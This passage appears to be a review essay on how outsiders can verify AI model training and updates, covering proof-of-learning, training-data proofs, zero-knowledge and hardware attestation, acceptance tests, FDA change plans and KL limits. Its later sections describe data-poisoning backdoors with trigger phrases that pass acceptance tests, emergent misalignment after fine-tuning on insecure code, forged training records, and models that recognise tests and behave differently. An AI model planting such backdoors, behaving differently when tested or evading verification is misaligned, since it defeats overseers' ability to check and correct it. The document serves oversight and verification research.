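Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, worked out how to check a transcript without repeating the whole run. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove that it had trained the model. During training the owner logs the intermediate weights and the indices of the examples in each batch. A verifier then picks some pairs of checkpoints that are $k$ steps apart. For each pair it loads the earlier weights $W_i$, trains on the listed batches with the listed settings, and compares its own result $W'_{i+k}$ with the logged checkpoint. The segment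 passes if

$$\|W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k}\| < \varepsilon .$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is necessary because hardware rarely reproduces a run exactly. The verifier can check more segments for more confidence or fewer to save money.

The argument that training records are hard to forge is that training is easier to run forwards than backwards. A thief who has the final weights needs a plausible path to them, and Jia and colleagues argue that reconstructing one by inverting gradient descent takes at least as much work as training. Other researchers have since forged records with less work, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both resistance to forgery and scaling to large models as unsolved.

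An adaptation commitment also has to guard against cheating by the operator, who is better equipped than a thief. The operator trained the model, has the true transcript and may be willing to pay for a second run to hide the first. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, Proof-of-Training-Data, which should hold against any operator with a realistic amount of computing power. They offer a set of tests towards meeting it, but say that these are not provably secure.

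### A seed derived from the data

An operator that knows the current weights can design a batch whose gradient points wherever it likes, and with some skill it can get a similar effect by rearranging ordinary examples. It could use this to construct a respectable-looking dataset that leads to weights it really obtained in another way. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues take the choice of order away from the operator. The seed must be

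$$s = H\big(H(d_1), H(d_2), \ldots, H(d_n), s_{\text{rand}}\big),$$

where $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training examples and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the operator chooses. Public generators turn $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the data. The operator therefore has to settle on its examples before it knows what the weights will be when the program reaches each one. Changing a single bit of one example produces a new seed and an unrelated order, so an operator that swaps the dataset afterwards also has to explain why the checkpoints fit the old order.

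An operator can choose the number $s_{\text{rand}}$ freely, so it can run several experiments on the same data and, unless the promise requires it to report every attempt, keep whichever result it prefers.

Choi and colleagues extend the scheme to an operator that receives one dataset after another. The extended scheme computes a new seed for each dataset, which works as long as each dataset is too large for the operator to try every order. But they say it does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, where the data are unknown in advance. Cursor's Tab model is an example, because it learned from responses to its own latest version. When each collection of responses is used for only one training step, there is no order to randomize, and the operator knows the exact weights when it selects the data.

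### Traces of recent training data

Rerunning segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a verifier could apply to every segment. They found one in overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on examples it has trained on than on similar new ones. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define memorization as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d .$$

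Held-out examples come from the same dataset but are not used in training. Memorization of an example jumps at the first checkpoint after the program trains on it, then fades. The jump therefore appears at the matching checkpoint if the operator reports the true data for a segment, and is missing if the operator invented the checkpoint or trained on other data.

A verifier can turn this into a statistical test by measuring how much memorization of each example changed between two checkpoints and taking the median change over the whole training set. If the reported order is false, an example from the supposed segment should exceed that median about half the time. If 65 of 100 sampled examples exceed it, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is about 0.002.

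A variant of the test estimates how much of the reported data the operator left out of training. The verifier finds the level that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Few of the examples the program trained on should fall below it, but about 10% of the omitted ones should, because they behave like held-out examples. So if 1% of a segment's reported examples fall below the level, the operator omitted at most about 1/10 of the segment.

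Choi and colleagues tried these tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developer had released the exact order of the training data. Memorization of each segment's data peaked at the matching checkpoint, and a sample of 1% of the data was usually enough to show this. The pattern was clearer in larger models. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and by then had almost disappeared in the smallest Pythia model.

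They then simulated four kinds of false record with GPT-2:

| What the operator does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Joins the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another, to hide the second run's early data | An abrupt jump in the weights, and no lasting memorization of the data reported before the join |
| Smooths over such a jump with invented checkpoints, made by averaging two real ones | A normal-looking loss, but no memorization peak at the invented checkpoints, even with a 1% sample |
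| Adds undeclared data to one segment: 50% more web text or 5% more computer code | Nothing in the memorization test, but an unusually large change in the weights, which rerunning the segment confirms |
| Omits 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's reported data | An estimate of omitted data well above that for an honest segment, even in the 5% case |

The memorization test cannot find added data because the verifier does not know which examples to look for. The verifier can find the addition only by rerunning parts of the training, and only if it chooses the right segments. Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest addition to a few segments and cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden triggers planted with a few examples. This is a serious gap if the developer has made a promise about the model's behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, training on ten examples was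 enough to make a model answer many harmful requests, although those ten examples were the whole run.

The tests take about 1.3% as much compute as training. They run on a 1% sample and require four loss calculations per example, each using about a third of the compute of a training computation. The 1.3% figure excludes the rerunning, which is the part that detects added data.

### A blueprint for each attempt

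Operators often experiment before they settle on a procedure, and a rule that requires a record before training can allow for this. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do so for scientific work. A scientist first experiments freely without keeping an official record. When a candidate is ready, the scientist posts a blueprint with the dataset, architecture, hyperparameters and procedure to a ledger, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and only then carries out the run that counts. If that run fails, the scientist posts a new blueprint, and the ledger keeps the old one along with the verdict. An adaptation commitment could work the same way, letting an operator change its learning rate as long as it announces the change first.

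At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), the scientist hashes all the checkpoints from that epoch into a tree and posts the root. The verifier then reruns randomly chosen segments. The scientist can delete the remaining checkpoints, which in the tests cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The verifier also trains a reference model under the same blueprint and compares its gradient statistics with those the scientist reports.

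Nguyen and colleagues tested three types of small network with about 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In the dishonest runs, the trainer reversed the sign of some gradients, corrupted part of the training data, or skipped part of the training and filled in the record with copied statistics. The verifier reran 10 segments of 50 steps each. Depending on the network type, the system accepted 3.7% to 5.7% of dishonest runs. It rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one type and none for the other two.

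Rerunning did nearly all the work. It exposed every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, because these changed every step. Skipped training was harder to find. If the scientist fakes a share $f$ of the segments and the verifier draws $k$ of them, the chance that all $k$ are genuine is at most about

$$(1-f)^k .$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, this chance is 35%, and in the tests 31% to 47% of such runs passed. Drawing 29 segments would lower the chance to below 5%. The comparison of statistics could not distinguish copied numbers from genuine ones.

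The runs with corrupted data failed because the verifier reran the segments with the clean data named in the blueprint. If the blueprint had named the corrupted data, the same runs would have passed. SciCheck only checks whether a run matches its blueprint, so others have to judge the blueprint itself.

Rerunning the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure used 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to train the model again, mainly because of the verifier's reference run. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger itself. Their largest network is about 250 times smaller than the GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues used, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate the procedure would be, or what resources it would need, for a commercial language model.

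### Trade secrets

A company might object that a full transcript contains everything it most wants to keep from competitors, along with its users' private data. Supporters of records answer that an operator can commit to a record without publishing it. Under Shavit's proposal, the operator first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that is cut off from the outside world. Programs there confirm that the transcript matches the hashes, rerun some segments and check that the run followed the agreed rules. The verifier learns only the results.

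Such a cluster may be hard to maintain, because it has to reproduce the operator's training closely. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could instead rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save more frequent checkpoints, repeating this until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to check. They still consider confidentiality a significant obstacle and leave solving it to future work.

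Cryptography could in principle remove the need to show anyone the data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For training, the statement would be that the declared procedure, applied to the data with a given hash, produces the weights with a given hash. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that works this way and then lets auditors ask further questions about the hidden data and model. According to the survey, training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model because it takes far more computation, each step depends on the last, and many of the choices are random.

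Proving time varies widely. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a proof system for training, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Akgül and colleagues report much lower times for language models trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof | Time for 1,000 steps |
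|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step | About 250 hours |
| Akgül and colleagues | Each fine-tuning step, tied to a manifest of the data | Language model with LoRA | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | About 5 to 9 hours |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a test | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds per test | Does not depend on steps |
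| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a test | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per test | Does not depend on steps |

If the figures from Akgül and colleagues hold up, an operator could prove a modest fine-tuning run overnight, and a verifier could check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. The figures warrant caution because they come from a single preprint, whose literature review includes unrelated material on Wi-Fi gesture recognition and facial expressions. The claimed proving time per step is also roughly 30 to 50 times shorter than Kaizen's for VGG-11, even though language models are usually much larger.

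Specialized hardware can verify a run with less computation, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded, and an outsider can check the signature. This establishes which program started, but the program itself has to hash its inputs and report the result to establish which data it processed.

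Until recently, such environments ran mostly on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which the protected processor keeps the random numbers, the weights and the optimizer state, an unprotected graphics chip computes the gradients, and the processor recomputes a random sample of them. Newer graphics chips have their own protection. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 leaves its main memory and the direct links between chips unencrypted, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same protection for the B100's whole generation of chips. But the operator usually keeps the machines in its own building, and Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat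 its attestation. Shavit would therefore add physical inspections, since most such attacks leave visible damage.

Liang and colleagues consider a cryptographic proof of the whole run to require too much computation for large language models, and their system avoids it. The operator commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses the test material, and the operator proves what score those weights achieve on it. They timed the network's main operations separately, and checking takes less than half a second. The proof covers neither the training data nor the learning rate. It would suit a customer who cares only about how the updated model performs.

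## The case for testing the updated model

A customer who has built a product on a model wants later versions to behave as the tested one did. The customer cares whether the operator trained the next version for 500 steps or 5,000 only if it changes the outputs. On this view, the operator should be free to choose how it trains the model as long as every update passes an acceptance test.

Kim and colleagues trained a model on ten examples. A test that included harmful requests would have immediately exposed how the training changed it, whereas someone with only a full record of the run would have had to work out what effect ten examples could have.

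Some companies want regulators to take the same approach. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry statement in the German parliament's lobby register, calls direct evaluation of a model's capabilities the best metric. It argues against compute thresholds because they can miss large gains from small amounts of training.

### The terms of a test

A promise to "test every update" commits the operator to very little. It has to state where the test prompts come from, how it scores the responses, what score counts as a pass and how many prompts it will use. The last of these limits how rare a fault the test can find. If the updated model gives unsafe responses to a share $p$ of requests and the tester draws $n$ requests at random, the chance of seeing no unsafe response is

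$$(1-p)^n .$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one occurrence, the tester needs 299 requests if the probability $p$ of an occurrence per request is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and about 300,000 if it is 0.001%.

The operator should also not know the test prompts during training, since it could train on them. Liang and colleagues' proof system already guards against this. The test also needs a rule on retries, because a bad model with a 10% chance of passing one test has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. An operator that can keep retrying will eventually pass.

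### A plan approved in advance

Medical regulators have had to settle many of these terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that analyses scans, before they go on sale. If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

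FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 and kept the plan's three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The details below come from the 2024 text.

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it expects afterwards. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient or accepting images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update, whether software will install the changes automatically, and whether all devices will get the same version or each hospital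 will get its own. FDA suggests limiting how much an automatic update may change.

The modification protocol has four components:

| Component | What the manufacturer describes |
|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect, label, store and control new data; how it will keep test data separate from training data; whether the data represent the patients who will use the device |
| Re-training | The aim of retraining, the parts of the model that may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data |
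| Performance evaluation | The study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, all fixed beforehand |
| Update procedures | How it will install the update, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards |

In its guidance on re-training, FDA asks manufacturers to justify each planned change to hyperparameters, as it does for a change in the number of layers. The body of the guidance sets no cap on the learning rate or the number of steps. A manufacturer could therefore get authorization for a plan that allows a higher learning rate, provided that it justifies the increase and the resulting model passes its tests.

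FDA is stricter about the result. The protocol should state that if an update has an "unresolvable failure" in its evaluation, the manufacturer will record the failure and not implement the update. The manufacturer can retest if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a regulatory expert's commentary on the guidance, stresses that only an unresolvable failure blocks an update. This is reasonable when a broken test computer caused the failure, but it makes the promise not to implement a failed update depend on how causes are investigated. A language model operator that decided the causes itself, with nobody to check them, could retest whenever it liked.

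FDA also wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose an update is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the version before it. Ten updates could then lower accuracy from 92% to 82% while passing every test. If the same tolerance also applied to a comparison with the original, the second update would fail.

In the impact assessment for the whole plan, the manufacturer compares the device with each change made separately to the unmodified device, and weighs the benefits against the risks, including unintended bias. It then explains how its tests will keep the device safe. Because two changes can each pass their own test and still cause problems together, the manufacturer also explains how each change affects the others and what all of them do in combination.

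The guidance is not binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

FDA leaves the hyperparameters largely to the manufacturer but restricts other parts of the training recipe. Mondaq also describes the 2025 version this way: the manufacturer avoids a new application only if it follows the plan's steps for data, training and testing. FDA can rely on tests more than a general customer can, because a device has a stated use and doctors can often establish the right answer for each test case. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of uses.

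The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included a broader test. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry statement, the draft exempted some modified models from another round of safety measures if they scored no higher than the original on leading capability benchmarks. Limiting capability does not preserve a model's refusals, so the draft had separate conditions, including one on weakened safeguards. The statement argues that parity with the original in most benchmark categories should be enough. It also acknowledges that models quickly reach the top of existing benchmarks and that standards are lacking, so it proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to compute thresholds.

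### Limiting the change in outputs

An operator that cannot list every behaviour worth testing could instead limit how much the outputs change overall. The usual measure is KL divergence. For one prompt, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the old model gives response $y$ and $Q(y)$ the probability that the new one does. Then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every response with the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer a request, and the old model refuses with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.5. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. Swapping the models gives about 0.51, so anyone making a promise about the divergence has to specify the direction.

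A limit on the KL divergence $D$ between the original and updated models' responses to a prompt limits how much any behaviour on that prompt can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of responses changes by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. If the divergence is at most 0.02, the probability of refusal can change by at most 10 percentage points, whatever data or learning rate produced the update. A cap on parameter displacement does not guarantee this by itself.

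In practice an operator would report the average divergence over many prompts, which is weaker than a limit on each prompt. Suppose the new model is identical to the old one on 999 prompts out of 1,000, and its probability of refusing the remaining prompt falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The divergence on that prompt is about 3.8, but the average is only 0.004. A promise could also cap the divergence on each prompt, but only for prompts that someone measures.

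### KL divergence and forgetting

Experiments give some reason to prefer limits on outputs to limits on weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns a new task. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters, then measured performance on the new task and on unrelated ones.

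Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the old ones nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

To find out what predicted forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues turned to a much smaller problem that they could run many times. They trained a three-layer network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For each candidate measure they fitted a curve to the results and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

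| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old model to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model to old | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergences on the new task alone, so an operator could calculate them without data from earlier tasks. For the language models, KL divergence from old to new gave an $R^2$ of 0.71, a weaker fit that they attribute to noisy estimates.

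The supplied answers mattered more than the training method. Two arbitrary ways of labelling the digits produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but both fell on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the old model's outputs, supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning usually does well because it trains on the model's own attempts, which keeps the new outputs near the old ones. Another group had credited reinforcement learning's use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task and found that training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well.

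These results weaken the case for limiting how far the weights move. Forgetting sometimes followed a small change in the weights and was sometimes absent after a large one. Kim and colleagues did find that unsafe responses increased with distance, but they mainly varied the settings. Distance may be a better guide when the data stay the same, which they don't for an operator that collects new responses every day.

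A KL limit cannot be arbitrarily tight if the operator wants the model to learn. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly with probability $c$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the closest model that is always right keeps the old model's correct answers in their old proportions and drops the rest. Each correct answer becomes $1/c$ times as likely, so the divergence from the new model to the old is

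$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{1}{c} .$$

This is 0.69 if the old model was right half the time and 2.3 if it was right one time in ten. An operator would need to allow at least this much on the new task and apply tight limits only to prompts about other things.

The evidence is also too narrow to support a commitment. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old skills, and they did not test the largest models. They measured forgetting mostly by accuracy on standard tests. A model could keep its score on all of them and still start giving one group of users worse advice.

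### Safety cases for training

Some developers now want evidence about a model before they finish training it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the idea to training. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its guidelines are still provisional. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and from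 there to the public.

### Faults that the test does not cover

The main objection to acceptance tests is that they sample behaviour and can miss whatever the sample leaves out, including rare faults. A test of 520 prompts has about a 0.5% chance of triggering a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests. Cursor's Tab handled 400 million requests a day, and at that volume the same fault would occur about 4,000 times daily.

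More prompts would solve that problem if they resembled real use, but often they do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The order of the training data can also produce misbehaviour that standard tests miss, and two checkpoints with similar test results can behave differently after the same further training. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently in it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track this and set thresholds that block further progress.

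Defenders of testing reply that tests can improve. OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations, and says that better results on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. It also began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. Defenders can add that the alternatives have the same limitation, because a customer cannot work out from a learning rate or a list of training examples which untested behaviour has changed.

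The reply is persuasive about faults that have already occurred, although the evidence is a company's account of its own work. Somebody still has to be the first to encounter each new kind of fault. At OpenAI, a small group of employees encountered it first, and the company could withdraw the model. If an update goes to every user within hours, customers would encounter the fault first. An operator that commits to a test should therefore also commit to trying each update on a few users first, monitoring the results and keeping the previous checkpoint ready to restore.

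## How much the choice of data changes at fixed hyperparameters

A limit on the learning rate and the number of steps leaves the operator free to choose the data. In the one-weight example, two steps on example A at a learning rate of 0.1 take the weight from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19, while two steps on example B take it to −0.5 and then to −0.75. Both runs start from the same weight, use plain SGD and stay within the same limit.

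For plain SGD with a constant learning rate, the whole run adds up to

$$w_T - w_0 = -\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(w_{t-1}, B_t),$$

where $g(w, B)$ is the gradient on batch $B$ at the weights $w$. The promise fixes $\eta$ and $T$, and the batches supply the gradients. Under Adam the data mainly decide the direction of a step, but under plain SGD they affect its length too, which is why B moved the weight four times as far as A.

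This example doesn't show how large the effect is in a language model, where different batches of ordinary text might change its weights in much the same way. Researchers have measured the effect by training copies of one model on different data with the same hyperparameters.

### Three sets of programming examples

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

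The experiment had two control datasets. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe all three and trained new models on them:

| Dataset | The user's request | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A programming task that does not ask for insecure code | Insecure code, without a warning |
| Secure | The same task | Secure code |
| Teaching | An explicit request for insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as a class | The same insecure code |

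In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) count 6,000 examples each in the insecure and secure sets. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each dataset for one pass, with a batch size of 4 and a learning-rate multiplier of 2. At that batch size, one pass over 6,000 examples takes 1,500 steps.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compared the insecure and secure sets on four models and kept the recipe the same within each model. They asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o grade how well aligned the answers were, from 0 to 100:

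| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

With identical settings, the choice of data made a difference of 21 to 52 points. The GPT-4o result is the easiest to interpret, because it still answered coherently after training on the insecure code (95.8 out of 100). Qwen3's coherence fell below 52 on both datasets, so the recipe itself damaged that model. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

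The training recipe differed between models. For the two Qwen models, Costa and Vicente trained LoRA's small set of additional weights at a learning rate of 0.0002, which fell steadily during the run. For the GPT models, they trained all the weights and used the same learning-rate multiplier of 2 as Dubiński and colleagues. The multiplier scales OpenAI's default, so it does not specify the learning rate itself.

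The measured rate of misbehaviour also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study reported 20% misaligned answers on eight questions its authors had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

### The same answers with a different request

The teaching set has the same answers as the insecure set, and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on either write insecure code about equally often. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching set with seven seeds, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. A reviewer who read only the answers could not tell a dataset that causes broad misbehaviour from one that mostly does not.

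The misbehaviour came back when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the same questions in text that resembled the teaching requests. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) looked for the difference in the gradients. He calculated them for examples from the insecure and teaching sets in an aligned Qwen model with 32 billion weights, without training on either set. Gradients were often similar within a dataset but often at right angles or negatively correlated between datasets, even though the model had to predict the same code. Giordani concludes that training on the two datasets would change the model in different and possibly opposing directions.

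The word "opposing" may be too strong, because Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before comparing. If he used the mean over both datasets, the subtraction alone would put the two groups on opposite sides of zero, just as subtracting 10, the average of 9 and 11, leaves −1 and +1. The comparison still shows that the wording of a request changes what the model learns from the same answer.

### What fewer steps can prevent

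Work by Schreiber and Goldstein offers support for fixing the hyperparameters. They trained 12 openly available models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each, and scored completions of 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Three other models were significantly more misaligned with only one seed.

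The misalignment also tended to appear late. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during a run of about 40 steps and looked for the last one at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than the matching secure-code model. One DeepSeek run still passed this test at step 8, when it had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the operator could have stopped before the misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the new skill. The researchers could not save checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This shrank the gap between the secure and insecure versions from 2.38 points out of 10 to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of the skill.

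Hyperparameters can prevent much of the damage, but the step limit that works depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only about 39% of the new task. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. Part of the reason is that their test covers safety and harm, which is close to what the models learn from the medical data. Still, an operator's promise to keep to a step budget that was safe for code would have given little assurance about a medical dataset. Stopping early may also conceal a problem, because the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts.

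### How few examples are enough

In these experiments every insecure example is of the harmful kind. An attacker who can slip only a few documents into the data has a harder task. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the data, the measure researchers had long used. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed in documents meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase (in this case, producing gibberish).

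Souly and colleagues trained three models with different seeds for each configuration. Their attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. It worked on the largest model even though that model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

They also varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% while training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights for a fixed 300 steps. This time the poison was meant to make the model switch from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger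 the model behaved normally, so it would have passed an acceptance test that lacked the trigger.

The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues gives some idea of why dilution need not help. For $k$ swapped examples out of $n$, the convex version is $\tfrac{2kL^2}{n}\sum\eta_t$. An operator that makes one pass through the data, one example at a time, takes $n$ steps. At a constant learning rate the sum is $n\eta$, and the bound becomes

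$$\frac{2kL^2}{n}\cdot n\eta = 2kL^2\eta .$$

The size of the dataset cancels out of the formula. This does not prove that poisoning works, because the formula is just an upper limit and neural networks do not meet its assumptions. But adding clean data strengthens the guarantee only if the number of steps stays fixed as the dataset grows. That limit on steps would help against an outside attacker, because the program would draw fewer of the poisoned examples, but not against an operator that chooses which examples to draw.

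Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Packing many poisoned examples into each batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

### Ordinary data

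One could object that these datasets are too strange to matter, since nobody would knowingly update a product on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives this objection some support. It examines 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects, and finds that the subject shows up in the models' internal activations even on unrelated text. The paper suggests that overfitting may be the cause and that such models may be poor stand-ins for broadly trained ones. It also reports that mixing in other data during training mostly removes the traces.

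Mixing in harmless data also changes the behaviour, though less than it appears to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code combined with harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the model was also told to format its answers like code, the rate was 22.3% for a mix with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. The harmless data taught the model to behave well in conversation but left much of the bad behaviour in place elsewhere.

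Fine-tuning on data that contains no bad behaviour can also weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Alpaca and Dolly, though Kim and colleagues later reduced the loss with better settings. The result of a second 2024 study, by He and colleagues, is harder to attribute to poor settings. According to a summary by Reddy and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen for their likely effect on safety raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples from the same kind of data. A disproportionate number of the chosen examples were lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

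This result should worry someone who relies on a record of where data came from. Every one of the 100 examples came from a reputable public dataset, and the damage came from how they were selected.

### Working backwards from the finished model

In principle, an operator can calculate what each example contributes to the finished model by differentiating through the training run. Each example $i$ gets a multiplier $a_i$ that scales its gradient. The multiplier is normally 1, and setting it to 0 drops the example. The final weights depend on these multipliers, and so does any score $\varphi$ computed from the weights. The derivative $\partial\varphi/\partial a_i$ measures how fast the score changes as example $i$ counts for more.

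The run on A and then B, which ended at −0.45, is short enough to do by hand:

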